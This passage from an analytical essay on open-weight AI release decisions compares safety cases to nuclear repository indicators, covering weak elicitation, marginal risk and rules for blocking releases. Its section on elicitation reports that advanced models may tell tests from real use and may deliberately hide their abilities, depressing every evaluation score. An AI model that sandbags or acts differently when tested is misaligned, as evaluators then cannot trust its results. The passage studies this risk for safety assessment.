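An open-weight release would fail this calculation. One of the seven components is the probability that the developer takes the model offline within a day of learning that the safety case no longer holds. Once the weights are published, that probability is zero, so the product is zero.

Barrett and colleagues also questioned their assumption that components are independent, since several may rely on the same staff and budget. They noticed that a more thorough case can score worse, because each additional claim adds some doubt. As a partial remedy, they suggested giving extra credit when two pieces of evidence for the same claim rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. Repository operators who want credit for a second indicator must likewise show that it relies on a sufficiently different mechanism from the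 first.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and studies of how much models help people. It finds that developers, under their own policies, mostly judge one risk at a time, and that the policies don't make clear how to judge the total. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its means of managing hazards at release.

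Tse and colleagues come closest to a method for combining measures before an open release. They want developers to judge four factors together instead of setting a separate test for each: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can withstand. But the factors have no common unit and the framework assigns them no weights, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

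No developer seems to have published a safety case for an open-weight release that combines its measures by a stated rule and gives an overall level of confidence. OpenAI published several kinds of results for gpt-oss and its advisory group's conclusion, but no formula for weighing them. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's delay in publishing the GLM-5.3 weights as an example of staged release, but their framework appeared only in November 2026, after the weights were public.

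### Weak elicitation as a shared error

An error in a repository's release model affects every indicator calculated from it. The most likely counterpart for AI is weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do.

| Measure | Effect of weak elicitation |
|---|---|
| Capability after retraining | The score is too low |
| Filtering of training data | The effect seems to last longer than it would against a better attack |
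| Trial with novices | The benefit looks too small if participants use the models poorly |
| Lag behind closed models | Too long if only the open model is affected; roughly right if both are affected equally |
| Marginal risk | Too small if only the new model is affected; too large if only the existing models are |

The first three errors all make a release look safer than it is, so a developer could pass three tests because of the same flaw. Better prompts or training data might change all three results. Simulated tampering gives a better estimate of worst-case behaviour than testing the untouched model. Tse and colleagues write that it gives "tighter upper bounds", but the result is still only a lower bound, as it was for gpt-oss.

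Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Clymer and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately hide its abilities. Either behaviour could lower scores in every test where the model performs the task, even when different organisations run the tests.

A repository engineer who doesn't know how permeable the rock is can calculate the dose with a pessimistic value. The nearest equivalent for AI is a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, but companies often leave such margins out. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of a dangerous task. A model that can't do even those is probably far from being able to do the dangerous task itself.

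Weak elicitation still affects AI measures less broadly than a faulty release model affects repository indicators. It does not affect estimates of how many people want to cause harm, how hard materials are to obtain or how quickly defenders repair software. Evidence on these points can add more to a safety case than another capability test can. Improving elicitation would strengthen all the measures that do depend on it.

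### Blocking a release and approving one

The best argument for combining AI measures is that none is sufficient alone, but any of them can give a reason to delay release. A model may do badly on written tests and still be dangerous after retraining. It may also give novices little help while saving an expert months of work. A developer that sets a limit for each measure in advance, and withholds the weights if the model exceeds any of them, doesn't need a common unit or an overall probability. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes one such limit, calling it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction, whatever its other results.

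Crude tests are also useful under this rule. Weak elicitation can hide an ability but can't create one, so a dangerous result is usually more reliable than a reassuring one. A dangerous result can still be misleading if the model cheated or the test is a poor stand-in for the real task, but the developer can investigate those possibilities before publishing anything.

Under this rule, as with repository indicators, each additional test that can block a release makes it more likely that a harmless model fails one by mistake. Users, researchers and defenders then have to wait for models that would have helped them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their marginal risk framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release or what is lost by withholding it. A rule based only on failures leaves these out too. Since the developer can still publish later, the delay may be acceptable for the most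 severe risks, but it would be harder to justify for minor ones. Some measures, such as the lag behind closed models, can't be grounds for blocking a release because they don't measure danger.

The best argument against combining the measures is that several weak passes can look like proof of safety. Suppose a developer reports that its retrained model stayed below a danger threshold, that filtering withstood an attack, that novices gained little and that existing models are almost as capable. Readers may see four separate reasons to approve the release. But the first three results could all come from weak elicitation, and the fourth might only mean that earlier releases had raised the baseline. A regulator who doubts a repository's flux and concentration indicators can still base the decision on a dose limit, but AI has no equivalent, which makes it tempting to count the passes.

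Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can create a false sense of safety because they can't rule out unknown risks. This objection seems right when a developer treats passing results as evidence that a model is safe, but it doesn't apply when the developer uses several measures to find reasons for delay. A developer can defend a rule that any serious failure blocks a release without claiming that a model that passes every measure is safe.

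Approving a release also requires someone to look for what the tests missed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts prepare a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for reviewers to consider alongside the developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues describe outside reviewers who discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. For an open-weight model, this review has to happen before the developer uploads the weights.
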